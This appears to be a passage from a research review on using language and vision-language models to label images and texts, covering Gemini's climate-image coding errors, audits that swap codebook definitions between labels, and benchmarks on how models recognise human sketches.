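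But 31% is also poor, and macro accuracy doesn't fully show how poorly Gemini did. It gives each of the 13 categories equal weight, although one of them, "No consequences", covers 43,000 of the 46,988 images with an accepted label. When every image counts equally, Gemini was right on 35% of them.

### Labels that began with a Gemini model

There is reason for some caution about Gemini's lead on the larger collection, because the labels came from descriptions written by earlier Gemini models, and the new model may describe pictures much as they did. Removing rejected labels from the test also removed many images that the earlier models had described badly.

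Having people check a model's labels doesn't fully solve this. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a language model. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the majority label of workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, so the score rose because the suggestions had changed the workers' labels.

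This may happen less with images. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people label objects in photographs with and without a proposed class. People leaned towards the proposed class in some collections, for example on kitchen objects, but the effect was weak or absent in a collection of street scenes. I therefore expect a proposed label to matter little for "polar bear" and more for "other setting".

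The workers in the climate study accepted 96% of the labels for animals but only 67% for setting and 72% for type, so they didn't accept everything. Gemini also came first on the smaller collection, where experts had chosen the labels without its help. It was therefore probably the best of the models tested, but the size of its lead on the larger collection is uncertain.

### Mistakes that run one way

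In most of its common mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite confused categories with related meanings. The table shows some of these mistakes and the share of each category's images that the model put in the wrong category.

| Accepted label | Model's label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Other climate action | 32% |
| Human rights | Other consequences | 30% |
| Infographic | Data visualisation | 29% |
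| Other setting | Indoor space | 28% |
| Sea level rise | Floods | 24% |
| Meme | Illustration | 22% |
| Fish | Invertebrates | 17% |
| Biodiversity loss | Drought | 17% |

Many of the confusions ran in one direction. The model labelled polar bears as land mammals and pets as farm animals, but not the reverse. Prasse and colleagues suggest that it overuses general categories and those common in its training data.

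This fits polar bears, politics and human rights, but "other setting" showed the opposite pattern. The model recognised only 2% of images with that label and usually chose a more specific setting, such as an indoor space or a residential area. Some of these answers may have been better than the accepted label. All three workers accepted the proposed setting for only 32% of images, and a worker could accept "other setting" for a room without considering "indoor space".

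Sea level rise and floods pose a different problem. A photograph of a street under water doesn't show why the water is there, so the model may have detected everything in the image that a person would and still lacked the information needed to choose the label.

### What the prompts changed

The researchers chose their prompts by testing nine combinations of prompt elements on the expert-labelled images, with five paraphrases of each. The shortest prompt only described the task and listed the categories. Longer ones added explanations and examples, a definition of the whole dimension, an instruction to think step by step, or advice on which part of the image to look at.

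Explanations and examples helped on every dimension except type of image, and they helped most on consequences. That is plausible, because "rising temperature" could mean a thermometer, a map or a sunbather, and a codebook has to say which of them count. Climate action, the most abstract dimension, gained a little more from a definition of the dimension itself. For type of image, the bare list worked best. People use words like "meme" and "infographic" online all the time, so the model probably had a serviceable idea of them already, and an explanation could only get in the way, as the words "slides or graphics" seem to have done for the smile frame. (The next section looks at whether models follow definitions at all.)

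The size of the gain on consequences is unclear. Prasse and colleagues report a gain of about 0.3, which would be very large. But they also write in one place that models scored 0.3 to 0.8 higher on the expert-labelled collection than on the larger one, and in another that the difference was 0.03 to 0.08. Only the smaller range is possible for a model that already scores above 0.6. The gain from explanations might contain the same decimal-point error, although they give that figure twice.

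Telling the model to think step by step lowered accuracy on most dimensions. It helped only with the longest prompt, on climate action and consequences, but there it also made the results vary more. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) offers an explanation for similar results on closely related categories: once a model has misdescribed a detail, it tends to build on the mistake instead of going back to the image. After fine-tuning with rewards for correct answers, however, a model in that study scored about the same with written reasoning (75.6%) as without it (75.8%).

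The climate result also concerns only one phrase in a prompt. Prasse's team ran Gemini with minimal built-in reasoning and GPT-5.4 mini with none, so they didn't test how models trained to reason at length perform when allowed to do so.

### From single images to a whole collection

Prasse and colleagues argue that a model's errors on single images are "non-systematic", so the proportions for the whole collection remain accurate. Hopkins and King (2010), however, had warned in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that a method can classify a high percentage of text documents correctly and still give badly biased proportions.

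On the larger collection, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's labels and the accepted labels rounds to 0 for animals and is 0.01 for type of image. It is 0.15 for climate action and 0.23 for both consequences and setting. So the claim holds for at most two of the five dimensions.

The test is easy to pass even for animals. "No animals" makes up 94% of the accepted labels, so a program that always gave this answer would have a divergence of only about 0.03. Gemini had a lower divergence, but this mostly reflects its success with images that contain no animals.

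The detailed results allow a closer check. They give the model's recall, the share of a category's images that it found, and its precision, the share of the images it put in the category that belonged there. The number of images it put in a category is then

model's count = accepted count × recall / precision

The counts below are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Category | Accepted labels | Model's count |
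|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 195 | 180 |
| Fish | 450 | 275 |
| Invertebrates | 337 | 475 |
| Illustration | 2,668 | 1,790 |
| Poster or invitation | 2,750 | 4,490 |
| Wildfires | 638 | 795 |
| Rising temperature | 425 | 2,400 |
| No consequences | 43,000 | 13,500 |

The model's count of polar bears is close to the count from the accepted labels. But the model finds more invertebrates than fish, when the accepted labels show the reverse, and two and a half times as many posters as illustrations, when the two were about equal. These errors barely affect the divergence for the whole dimension, because most images contain no animals and most are single photos. They are still systematic, because the model mistakes one category for another and no errors in the opposite direction balance the counts.

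The model did much worse on consequences. It labelled about 71% of the images as showing a consequence of climate change, compared with 8% in the accepted labels. Some of its apparent false alarms may be errors in the accepted labels, since the workers had to judge whether an image "depicts or refers to" the label, a strange question to ask about "no consequences". But the model's proportions for consequences were also far off on the expert-labelled images, with a divergence of 0.13, compared with 0.02 or less on the other four dimensions. The poor results for setting and climate action may therefore be due more to the larger collection's labels and its more varied images.

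The published comparison for consequences probably also understates the difference between the accepted and predicted distributions. The paper reports a total variation of 0.46, where total variation is the share of labels that would have to change category to make two distributions equal. But total variation can't be smaller than the difference in any single category, and the accepted and predicted shares of "no consequences" differ by about 0.63.

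The images cover four years, but Prasse and colleagues compare proportions only for each collection as a whole, so their results don't directly test trends. Errors that stayed constant over time would not distort a trend. But the "rising temperature" label is risky to use for tracking trends, because about 86% of the images the model gave it belonged in other categories. A change in the label's count could easily come from a change in those images.

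Pipal and colleagues found a similar problem with video. Even when they gave each model the input on which it classified best, 45% of its estimates of a category's frequency were off by more than ten percentage points.

The correction from human labels described for videos also works for images. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) sets out one version, design-based supervised learning, in which experts label a sample drawn with known probabilities. In its simplest form, each item gets a corrected value:

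corrected value = model's label + (R / π) × (expert's label − model's label)

A label is 1 if the item belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't, R is 1 if an expert labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing the item for expert labelling. If experts label one image in a hundred, each error they find counts a hundred times. The mean of the corrected values is unbiased however poor the model is, but a poor model makes it less precise.

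The 50,000 checked climate images don't quite meet this condition. The researchers picked 45,000 of them to cover the variety of the collection and drew only 5,000 at random. When the workers rejected a label, nobody recorded the correct one, so the images on which the first models failed would need labelling again.

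## Definitions attached to the wrong labels

Explanations and examples in the prompt raised accuracy on most dimensions of the climate codebook, but a higher score doesn't show that a model applies the definitions it receives. A model that correctly labels something "protest" may be using the researcher's definition or the meaning it learned in training, and the two usually lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attached definitions to the wrong labels in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They used only text, so extending their results to images is an inference.

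The distinction matters when a definition departs from the word's ordinary meaning. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of two projects that record protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model with one fixed idea of "protest" would label events the same way for both projects, so its labels would be wrong for at least one of them.

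### How the audit works

In this example, several hundred people walk from a park to the state capitol to demand higher pay for teachers, and a human coder labels a news report of the event as MARCH. The definitions below are simplified illustrations.

| Label | Original definition | Definition after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| MARCH | People move along a route to make a demand | People gather in one place to support a cause |
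| RALLY | People gather in one place to support a cause | People move along a route to make a demand |

In the original codebook, the name and definition of MARCH both fit the report, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. After the swap, the definition that fits the report belongs to RALLY. A model that answers RALLY has followed the definition, and one that answers MARCH has kept the original label. The model may also choose another label, such as PROTEST, or give an answer that isn't a valid label.

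In the actual audit every label received another category's definition. Mishra and colleagues made ten such rearrangements and ran each on the same 1,000 texts from each of three collections that Halterman and Keith had prepared: US news reports about protests, short reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Their main model was Mistral-7B, a small open language model from 2023. (LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, which labelled the frames about depression, has the same language model inside it, though its further training on images may have changed how it handles definitions.)

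The table shows the averages over the ten rearrangements. The last column gives the share of definitions a model would follow if it picked labels at random.

| Collection | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Matched neither | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 8.3% |
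| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B kept the original label more often than it followed the definition in all three collections, and it followed definitions about as often as a random choice would have.

Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, did somewhat better on two of the collections in a smaller test with 200 texts per collection and one rearrangement. It followed the new definition on 24.5% of the reports in both news collections, but kept the original label on 57% of the protest reports and 45% of the violence reports. On the manifestos, it kept the original label for 99 of the 200 sentences and followed the new definition for none.

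### What the numbers can and can't show

About 64% of the US protest reports carry the label PROTEST, so a model that always gave that answer would have "kept the original label" more often than the tested model, which did so 55.80% of the time. In Halterman and Keith's earlier test, the same model labelled 63% of them correctly with an intact codebook. The small drop from that figure is a better sign that the definitions mattered little for these reports.

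The corresponding figure for the reports from Pakistan was 49%, and after the reassignment the model kept the original label on only 21%. The definitions clearly affected its answers, but most of the labels it chose fit neither the old codebook nor the new one.

Part of the reason may be that the reassigned entries contradicted themselves. In Halterman and Keith's version of the Pakistan codebook, the entry for assassination includes the murder of an imam, described as an ASSASSINATION because the attackers seem to have targeted him. Mishra and colleagues changed only the label of each entry, so an entry relabeled TERRORISM would still describe its own example as an ASSASSINATION. The 12.87% figure is therefore a weak measure of how well the model can follow a consistent definition.

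A model can also keep the original label without using its own concept of a march or a rally. Halterman and Keith found that Mistral-7B sometimes picked a label because the label's name appeared in the text. One article described about three dozen people outside a statehouse "for a rally" supporting the impeachment of President Trump. The human label was DEMONSTRATION, which fits the codebook's definition, but the model answered RALLY.

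They also ran a cleaner test of whether a model follows an instruction that is unexpected given its training. They added a rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present, and to pass it had to answer correctly for all four combinations of original and modified codebook and document. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on this test as well, even though no label had changed its meaning.

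The audit has two main limits. It covers only a few open models, none newer than Llama-3.3-70B from late 2024, and it tests whether a model accepts a swapped name, which researchers hardly ever ask for. A codebook normally shifts a category's boundary slightly and keeps its core. A person might well suspect a misprint on reading that a "rally" is a crowd moving along a route, but Mishra and colleagues didn't test any people. Their result is therefore strong evidence that these models prioritize a familiar name over a contradictory definition, but weaker evidence of how they handle definitions that only refine what the name suggests.

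### Training on a codebook's labels

If a model labels badly, a researcher can fine-tune it on texts that people have already labelled. Mishra and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of the three collections, and then repeated the audit. Both models improved at the ordinary task in all three. The table shows how their answers to the reassigned codebooks changed, in percentage points.

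| Model and collection | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, US protests | −3.92 | +10.81 |
| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | −0.18 | +29.44 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | −0.12 | +7.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, US protests | −2.97 | +9.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Pakistan | +1.15 | +18.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, manifestos | +1.96 | +4.63 |

The models kept the original label more often in every case, by 4.63 to 29.44 points. Adherence to definitions fell for both models on the protest reports. It rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos, by about 2 points, and the other three changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

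This is to be expected from how such training works. In Halterman and Keith's version, each training example contained the whole codebook, a document and the right label. Since the codebook never changed, a model could learn to produce the labels without using it. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82. (Weighted F1 counts common categories more heavily than macro-F1 does.) But fine-tuned models did poorly with a codebook they hadn't trained on, even after training on more than one. Halterman and Keith interpret this as overfitting and suggest that training on many more codebooks might still teach the general skill of following one.

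Researchers sometimes want a model to reproduce the coders' labels, because coders often follow rules that nobody has written down. Fine-tuning can teach a model these rules when a definition can't. In the protest data, an event that involved both a march and a crowd near its target could fit two categories. Halterman and Keith noticed that coders seemed to choose MARCH in such cases, although the codebook doesn't clearly say to. The coders of the depression frames did something similar when they counted a hand pointing at a caption as presenting.

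But it also passes on the coders' mistakes, and a model trained this way may be slow to change when the researcher revises the rules. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) separates errors in applying a definition from errors caused by an incomplete definition, and argues that a more accurate model reduces only the former. Correcting the results with expert labels, as described for the climate images, doesn't help with an incomplete definition either, since experts using it can produce the same wrong labels.

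### Labelled examples against definitions

Labeled examples influenced the models much more than definitions did. Mishra and colleagues searched the training data for the 8 to 20 texts most similar to the one being classified and put them in the prompt with their human labels. This raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on new Pakistan reports from 0.55 with the codebook alone to 0.77. On the manifestos the score rose from 0.40 to 0.55, and on the protest reports it barely changed.

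Most of that gain didn't require a language model. A program that took the most common label among the same retrieved examples achieved 93% of the improvement on the Pakistan reports and 75% of it on the manifestos.

The researchers then kept the retrieved texts but swapped the labels ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM on them, leaving the codebook correct. Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistan reports fell from 0.77 to 0.46. Of the reports it had previously given one of those two labels, 65% moved to the other. For Llama-3.3-70B, 79% did.

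The codebook did help the larger model on the manifestos, where the swap involved favourable mentions of welfare and of environmental protection. With relabelled examples alone, 71% of its relevant answers switched, compared with 9% when the prompt also included the correct codebook. The codebook prompt also listed the valid labels, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference. The effect of a definition therefore depends on the model and the categories, and welfare and the environment are probably easier to keep apart than assassination and terrorism.

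In the last step, the researchers relabelled the examples to match the reassigned definitions. Mistral-7B's score against the new labels had been between 0.021 and 0.025 when every definition had a new label but the examples kept their old ones. With the relabelled examples, it rose to between 0.485 and 0.704.

Mishra and colleagues correctly describe this as greater adherence to the new mapping, but it doesn't show that the model had started to use the definitions, because copying the neighbouring examples' labels would have been enough to produce the same result. If every label changes consistently, a vote among those examples is as accurate as before, since the winning label changes along with the correct one. The vote would have scored 0.52, 0.65 and 0.76 on the three collections, compared with 0.49, 0.50 and 0.70 for the model with both definitions and examples.

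This may not matter much to a researcher as long as the examples are right, but it does matter for the suggestion that a few dozen labelled frames could convey the looser use of "presenting". They might convey it, but good results on similar frames wouldn't show that the model had learned the concept. An unusual frame, unlike any of the labelled ones, would be a harder test.

### Definitions that move a boundary

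He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four small open models on distinctions closer to those in real codebooks. In their scheme, announcing a hunger strike counts as threatening, carrying it out as protesting, and ending it as yielding, although reports of all three may share most of their words. The models' average macro-F1 was 0.457 with only the names of the 15 categories, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 when the codebook added examples and rules for doubtful cases. So definitions that don't contradict the category names do help models make fine distinctions.

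Definitions also help when the label names are meaningless. When placeholders such as LABEL_1 replaced the names, the models reached a weighted F1 of 0.57 with short definitions and 0.52 with the longer codebook, but only 0.15 with examples and no definitions. When He and colleagues instead swapped the real names among the definitions, scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.19. In one case, the definition of a threat was labeled AID, but a model given text saying that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree still answered THREATEN instead of AID.

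He and colleagues acknowledge that some original names remained elsewhere in their prompts, which could have confused the models. But the pattern agrees with a control by Mishra and colleagues, which swapped the definitions of PROTEST and RALLY but kept the examples' old labels. Replacing the familiar names with neutral ones raised Mistral-7B's score on the protest reports from 0.22 to 0.48, though it made almost no difference on the manifestos. So at least some of the failure comes from the models' associations with familiar names rather than an inability to match a text with a description.

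He and colleagues also reversed the order of the codebook's entries, without changing any label or definition. This changed 21% of the answers but left accuracy at about 62%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) provides more evidence that models respond to definitions. The researchers asked nine language models to label online messages as toxic or hateful, and sometimes gave them the definition from a different dataset. With narrow definitions, such as those requiring an attack on somebody's race, religion or gender, the models flagged too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions, they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. Their stated confidence stayed between about 85% and 91% throughout, so it couldn't be used to detect a wrong definition.

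Giving the models the right definition raised their average accuracy by only about 2 points over naming the task alone. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the answers that the models had first got wrong, and 21% of the wrong answers they had given with more than 90% confidence.

The study's other measure suggests why. Besides accuracy, Casanova and colleagues report how often a model ranks a truly toxic message above a harmless one, which doesn't depend on the model's threshold for saying yes. This figure was 0.868 without a definition, 0.864 with the right one and 0.849 on average with the wrong ones. The definitions moved the models' threshold but barely changed how they ranked the messages.

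Casanova and colleagues also came close to measuring category expectations directly. They prompted each model to explain what makes content toxic, and calculated how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. On a given dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and dataset. The correlation doesn't establish that a closer concept caused the better labels, but researchers could use the similarity to choose between models before labelling anything.

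Newer models may be better at using a codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models. In one case, the researchers rewrote a vague codebook with clearer inclusion and exclusion rules. Agreement among the three human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the humans, while Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse. This suggests that Mishra and colleagues' main model is unusually poor at using detailed rules. The human gain may somewhat overstate the effect of the clearer rules, because the coders had rewritten the rules themselves and had already coded the same texts once.

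The same study found that models and people have trouble with the same texts. When two of the human coders agreed on a text, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time in the studies with more reliable coding. When the two disagreed, the match rate fell to 66%. The researchers conclude that the disagreement comes largely from ambiguous texts and rules.

That is persuasive for texts coded under one codebook, but it can't replace the audit, because people and models could agree either by applying the written definition or by sharing the same ordinary idea of the word. The rewritten codebook is better evidence that models apply the definition, since the answers changed along with the rules. Nobody appears to have run the reassigned-definition audit on the recent models that did well in that study, or on any released since.

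### Nearest equivalents with images

No published audit seems to have had a vision-language model label pictures using a codebook with reassigned definitions. The closest test, in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), gave CLIP-like models captions that name a bird's species and describe its features. A pretrained model matched 86% of cases with the correct captions. Swapping the descriptions between species lowered this to 77%, while swapping the names lowered it to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on bird photographs made the model depend on the descriptions even less, and swapping them then lowered the match rate by about 1 to 4 points instead of 10.

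Studies of ordinary CLIP have found similar results. *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (2024) found that adding random features to the category names hardly changed accuracy, while removing the names made it fall sharply. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) likewise reports that classification using written descriptions loses most of its accuracy without the names, and notes that the descriptions can be wrong for the images being classified. A language model given only the word "strawberry" will describe something red with green leaves, which doesn't help identify a strawberry in a pencil sketch.

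These results resemble those of the text audit but aren't the same finding, because a CLIP-like model can't be told that a word now has a different meaning. A caption with the wrong species name is just a partly false caption, and relying on the name is a sensible way to handle it.

Image guardrails, the models that decide whether a picture breaks a platform's rules, are a better parallel for moving a boundary, because the same picture can be acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed policy. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), guardrails trained under one fixed policy fit it too closely and get much worse when it changes. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the text models.

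Both papers then trained models to respond to the policy in force. *PolicyShiftGuard* used paired training cases around the policy boundary, and its model followed changed policies better than existing models did. This supports Halterman and Keith's guess that a model can learn to use a codebook if the codebook varies during training. But rules about harmful pictures are a rather special case, and nobody has shown that such training would make a model accept an unfamiliar use of a word like "presenting".

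## Sketches and other drawn styles

A quick sketch leaves out the colour, texture and background that usually go with a word, but it doesn't change what the word covers, as a new codebook can. Someone with four seconds to draw a crab may manage an oval and a few legs. Models that learned mostly from photographs may interpret those lines differently from people. Mukherjee and colleagues released the SEVA benchmark in 2023 to measure this difference.

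### Sketches against the clock

The researchers recruited 5,563 people online and showed them colour photographs of named objects, such as a lion, a banjo or a car. Each person had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing and had to make the object recognisable without adding text, arrows or background. Nearly 90% drew with a mouse or trackpad. Participants produced about 90,000 sketches of 128 concepts.

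Next, 1,709 people labelled 8,192 of the sketches. About a third of the labellers had also drawn for the study, but nobody saw their own drawings. For each sketch, labellers typed a guess and picked the matching entry from a list of 1,854 object names. They could give up to five guesses if they were unsure. Each sketch got at least 12 judgments.

The researchers tested 17 vision models. Most had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and one was CLIP. To get comparable answers, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each model to predict, from the model's internal representation of a sketch, which concept the person had been drawing. They trained the classifier on four-fifths of the sketches and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every sketch had been tested.

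SEVA measures how much of a sketch's meaning is still available inside a model trained on other pictures. Its classifiers were first trained on sketches of the same 128 concepts, so the results don't show what a pretrained model would call a sketch if someone simply asked it, as Liu and colleagues did with the gesture frame.

### Three ways of matching people

Mukherjee and colleagues compared people and models on accuracy, entropy (how widely the answers spread) and semantic neighbour preference. Semantic neighbour preference scores the wrong answers from 0 to 1. It is high when labels close in meaning to the right one, such as "lobster" for a crab, appear more often than distant ones, such as "chair", and about 0.5 when all labels appear equally often.

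A model can match people on any two of these and differ from them on the third. The table shows invented answers to one sketch of a crab.

| | Ten answers | Accuracy | Entropy | Wrong answers close to "crab"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 crab, 4 lobster, 4 shrimp | 20% | 1.52 bits | Yes |
| Model A | 2 crab, 4 chair, 4 comb | 20% | 1.52 bits | No |
| Model B | 2 crab, 8 lobster | 20% | 0.72 bits | Yes |
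| Model C | 4 crab, 4 lobster, 2 shrimp | 40% | 1.52 bits | Yes |

Model A is as accurate and as uncertain as the people, but they can't make sense of its mistakes. Model B makes sensible mistakes but is too confident in them. Model C is better at the task than people.

The real human scores were low. (The entropies come without a unit, so they can be compared with each other but not with the bits in the table above.)

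| Drawing time | Accuracy | Entropy | Semantic neighbour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

Strict scoring makes the 19.9% accuracy for sketches that took up to half a minute look worse than it is. A guess counted only if it was the exact label, out of 1,854. The researchers also pooled all the guesses, so somebody who gave the right label along with four others apparently contributed one correct answer in five. Even for the four-second sketches, the neighbour score was above 0.5, so people's wrong guesses tended to be close to the right answer.

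These percentages aren't comparable to a model's accuracy because the classifiers had seen only 128 concepts and never gave any of the other 1,726 labels available to people. A classifier guessing at random would be right about 0.8% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for a person.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore sorted the sketches into types, such as lions drawn in four seconds, and tested whether a model did well on the same types as people and was uncertain about the types that people disagreed on. By this measure, a model could be far more accurate than people on every type and still count as well aligned.

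### How far the models fell short

Sparse sketches were harder for both models and people to recognise. When sketches were drawn with more time, accuracy and neighbour preference rose and entropy fell for both groups. The models that best predicted which sketches people would recognise also tended to match people's uncertainty most closely, and CLIP was among the most accurate models and the best aligned with people. But even the best model fell well short of the human ceiling on all three measures.

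The models differed reliably in how closely they matched people on accuracy and entropy, but not on semantic neighbour preference. Choosing a better model from this set would therefore have done little to make the pattern of mistakes more like people's.

Some of the shortfall may come from the classifiers. They were trained on what the person had been asked to draw, not on what other people took the drawing to be. If most people mistook a hastily drawn crab for a lobster, training still pushed the classifier towards "crab". The classifiers also chose from a short list of labels, which ruled out many of the mistakes people made. A classifier trained on the human answers might have come closer, and the difference would show how much of the gap comes from how the models represent the sketches. Even so, if a classifier trained on sketches still didn't share people's difficulties, that is fairly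 good evidence that the models represented the sketches differently from people.

### Sketches drawn by a model

CLIPasso, an algorithm from 2022, turns a photograph into a sketch with a fixed number of pen strokes. It adjusts the strokes until CLIP's internal representation of the sketch is close to its representation of the photograph. The sketches therefore give some idea of which lines most affect CLIP's representation.

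Mukherjee and colleagues used CLIPasso to draw the same 2,048 photographs in 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, and had 1,481 people label the results. At each level of detail, CLIPasso's sketches were about as recognisable as the human ones. But the labels people gave to the two kinds of sketch differed, and the difference, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, was largest when the sketches were sparse. When people couldn't include everything, they apparently kept different features from the ones CLIPasso kept.

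This conclusion needs some care because a four-second limit isn't equivalent to a four-stroke limit, so the pairing of levels is somewhat arbitrary. Also, when labels vary widely, two samples of them differ more by chance, and the researchers don't describe a baseline for this comparison based on random halves of the human labels. The finding that detailed sketches evoked similar meanings is more secure, since chance could only have made the meanings look less alike.

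### Asking for the style first

SEVA's models couldn't take instructions, so researchers couldn't try to improve their performance with a better prompt. *BenchLMM* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to do this for drawn styles. It asked VLMs questions about ordinary photographs and about cartoons, paintings, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects, with 100 images per drawn or handmade style. ChatGPT scored each answer by how close it came to a reference answer. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 81.5% on the photographs and averaged 62.6% across the five other styles. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 74.6% and 59.3%.

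The photographs and the artworks showed different scenes, so the artworks may also have come with harder questions. Cai and colleagues partly dealt with this by having the image generator DALL-E 3 redraw the photographs in each style. LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 57.1% on the redrawn pictures, much as it had on the real artworks, which suggests that style was a large part of the problem. (An image generator can also change what a picture shows, such as the number of forks on a table, so this isn't a perfect control either.)

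They then added one sentence to the prompt: "Determine the style of the image before answering the question." The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Kind of image | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | +5.8 | +3.6 |
| Infrared, X-ray and medical scans | +4.5 | +1.4 |
| Unfamiliar applications, such as driving or finding defects | +1.4 | +1.4 |

The gain was uneven even within the artistic styles. For LLaVA it was 10.3 points on paintings, 5.5 on sketches and only 1.1 on handmade objects. For the applications, Cai and colleagues suggest that a style can't supply specialist knowledge, which seems right, because recognizing a road isn't enough to determine when to turn.

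The prompt may have worked like the open-minded prompt for the depression frames, by telling the model not to expect a typical photograph. But the published results compare it only with the plain question, so an instruction to describe the colours first, or just to look carefully, might have helped as much. The 5.8-point gain also recovered less than half of the 15 points LLaVA lost when moving from photographs to artworks.

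### Newer models and the sketch in front of them

Tests suggest that a model can give human-like answers about a sketch while making little use of it. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) gave nine VLMs a finished sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked them to put the parts in the order the person had drawn them. People agree closely on this order for some things, such as aeroplanes and coffee cups, but much less for others, such as pigs and angels.

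Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from 2025, scored 0.88 for agreement with people on which of two parts came first. GPT-5 nano scored 0.81 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.80. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.46, no better than a random order. Models agreed more with the usual human order for objects on which people agreed more with each other.

Utintu and colleagues then repeated the test without the sketch. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.79 with the real sketch, 0.79 with a blank canvas and 0.83 with no image. It had evidently learned from text that people draw the body of a cup before its handle. LLaVA didn't need the sketch either. The researchers didn't run this check on the commercial models.

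This result is less damning than it sounds, because a finished drawing hardly shows which line came first, and a person would also have to rely on convention. The main test used only sketches drawn in the most common order, which makes convention the best possible guide. The result is still a useful warning, because without the blank canvas the scores would have looked like evidence that the models understood the drawings.

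In another part of the study, which did depend on the picture, the researchers asked open models where a named part was and checked which regions of the image the models' internal attention focused on. As the images changed from photographs to greyscale to increasingly sparse sketches, the attention was on the right part less often but stayed nearly as concentrated. In SEVA, sparse sketches had made both people and models spread their answers more widely. The two results don't contradict each other, because attention and answers are different measures, but here the concentration of the models' attention gave little indication that it was on the wrong part.

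A model also treated a question about a part as evidence that the part was there, even when it wasn't. When asked about parts that belong to other objects, it gave answers such as "the bell of the airplane is located at the top of the wing". This matters for anyone who uses yes-or-no questions to check what a drawing contains.

Models can also agree with people about how creative a drawing is without recognizing what it shows. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), language models rated the creativity of drawings and explained their ratings. For drawings that people could identify, the models correctly named the object in their explanations, at least roughly, 65.1% of the time. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with human ratings when they named the object correctly and 0.43 when they didn't. The correlation was highest, at 0.55, for drawings that people couldn't identify. Models and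 people apparently judged originality partly by similar cues that didn't depend on knowing what the drawing showed.

Daniilidou, Ilinykh and Maraev (2026), in *When social robots see our sketches*, had a VLM check drawings of objects and spatial relations in a language-learning exercise. The task was very hard for the model, and the results differed depending on whether it was scored on single objects and relations or on whole drawings. None of these newer tests compares the spread of names that models and people give to a sketch, so they don't show whether the gap in SEVA has closed.

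### Training on sketches, photographs and text together

If prompting recovers only part of the loss, the obvious alternative is to train a model on sketches. Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) argue in *O3SLM* that the main obstacle has been a lack of data combining sketches, photographs and written instructions. Sketch collections usually lack questions and answers, and it would be hard to find people to draw millions of objects by hand.

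A program drew most of the training sketches. It cut objects out of labelled photographs, turned them into line drawings and strengthened the edges. The first stage of training used 600,000 photographs, each with a sketch and a text that named the sketched object, described it and gave its position. The second stage used 215,000 examples of particular tasks and added human sketches, including some from QuickDraw, Google's online game in which players draw a named thing in under 20 seconds. Training started from LLaVA-1.5, so comparing the trained model with it shows what the training achieved.

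| Task, given a sketch of an object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | O3SLM-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it in a photograph with mostly one kind of object | 16.0% | 43.5% | 33.6% |
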